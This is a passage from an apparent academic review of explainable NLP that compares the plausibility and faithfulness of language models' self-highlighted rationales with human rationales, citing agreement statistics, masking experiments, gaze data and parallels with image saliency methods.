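Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *From Plausible to Actionable*, which discusses large language models that explain their own answers. They keep the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness but argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit these models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the output. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word is removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. They acknowledge that this last result can equally show that the explanation was unfaithful. They want researchers to also judge explanations by whether people can act on them, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

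### Language models that highlight their own reasons

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested both properties on the same highlights. The revised version covers four models, including Gemma3 and Qwen3. Each model classified a text and, if the classification was correct, marked the words that supported it. Brandl and Eberle measured agreement with annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

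| Task | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|
| Film reviews in English | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles, signs of excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News articles, signs of abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Claims about climate change | 0.12 to 0.24 |

For the reviews and news articles, the study then masked the marked words step by step and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The models' own highlights were overall at least as faithful as the human ones, especially over the first 10% of words. Agreement with people was slight on some of the news tasks, so highlights did not need to match human ones closely to be faithful. The study did not examine whether, text by text, the highlights closest to a human rationale were also the most faithful. It also left out wrong answers, where a plausible explanation does the most harm.

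Two attribution methods, LRP and the gradient multiplied by the input, were less faithful over the first few words. They often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens every text. However, Brandl and Eberle masked the human and model highlights in the most damaging order they could find, while for the attribution methods they followed each method's own ranking. Masking the models' highlights in random order had a weaker effect.

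In medical question answering, where models explain their answers in sentences, *LExT* (2025) found that Llama and Gemma did well on both plausibility and faithfulness, while BioMistral's explanations were highly plausible but poorly faithful. A plausibility score alone could not have separated these models. Faithfulness scores should also be read with caution, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

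### From pixels to words

| In images | In text |
|---|---|
| pixel or patch | word or token |
| fixations | reading time per word |
| sharpening or clicking on regions | highlighting words |
| a central blob as the baseline | random word scores as the baseline |
| agreement between two people's maps | agreement between two people's rationales |

Gaze and highlighting differ in text as they do in images. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) recorded people reading paragraphs to find the answer to a question, and tested how well reading times identified the words of the answer. The AUC was around 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German. Poor webcams explain part of the low scores, since volunteers with better recordings had median AUCs of 0.77 to 0.81. Gaze and highlighted answers still ranked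 five explanation methods similarly in 9 of 12 combinations of model and language. Gaze may therefore be good enough to rank methods by plausibility even when it is a poor guide to the exact words.

Centre bias in images has no single counterpart in text. When people mark much of a short text, any ranking of the words agrees with them fairly well. Random scores reached an AUPRC of 0.594 on the commonsense questions in *ERASER*, almost level with attention at 0.606. Reading order is another source of bias. Brandl and colleagues found that gaze matched the answer less well the later the answer came in the text, presumably because people had read everything before it and stopped once they found it. Models also give high scores to opening markers, which no annotator marks, so this positional bias lowers agreement, whereas centre bias raises it.

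Noise ceilings for highlighted text need the same care. DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for six collections, but for three of them they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own choices, which raises the figure. On the climate claims, Brandl and Eberle compared pairs of people and found agreement of only 0.36. Gemma3 scored 0.24 on the same claims, about two-thirds of that ceiling, but the model was compared with the annotators' combined highlights, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that some disagreement is legitimate. Two people may call a post hateful for different reasons, and scoring against a single reference rationale would count one of them as wrong.

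### Where the parallel fails

Deleting a word is cleaner than covering part of an image with a grey square, because it adds nothing to the input. But the result can be ungrammatical, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that unnatural text can make a language model refuse to answer. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining words. On the long news articles, Brandl and Eberle saw the models' confidence in the correct answer fall and then recover as they masked more words, probably because the articles contained conflicting evidence.

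A researcher can brighten every pixel of an image slightly and check that the explanation stays the same, but no change to a word is that slight. Jacovi and Goldberg give this as one reason robustness tests are hard to apply to language.

Text also comes divided into words and sentences, so a highlight is easy to count and delete, whereas researchers must choose the size of an image patch. Text still requires some choice of unit, since some datasets in *ERASER* have rationales made of whole sentences and others of single words. An explanation that picks one decisive word will score badly against a marked sentence.

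A highlighted word, unlike a fixation, is an annotator's report of why they chose a label, and that report can be wrong. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed. An annotator's rationale may therefore be a plausible but unfaithful account of their decision. A language model that learned from such rationales could reproduce the reasons people give without using the evidence that influenced their decisions.
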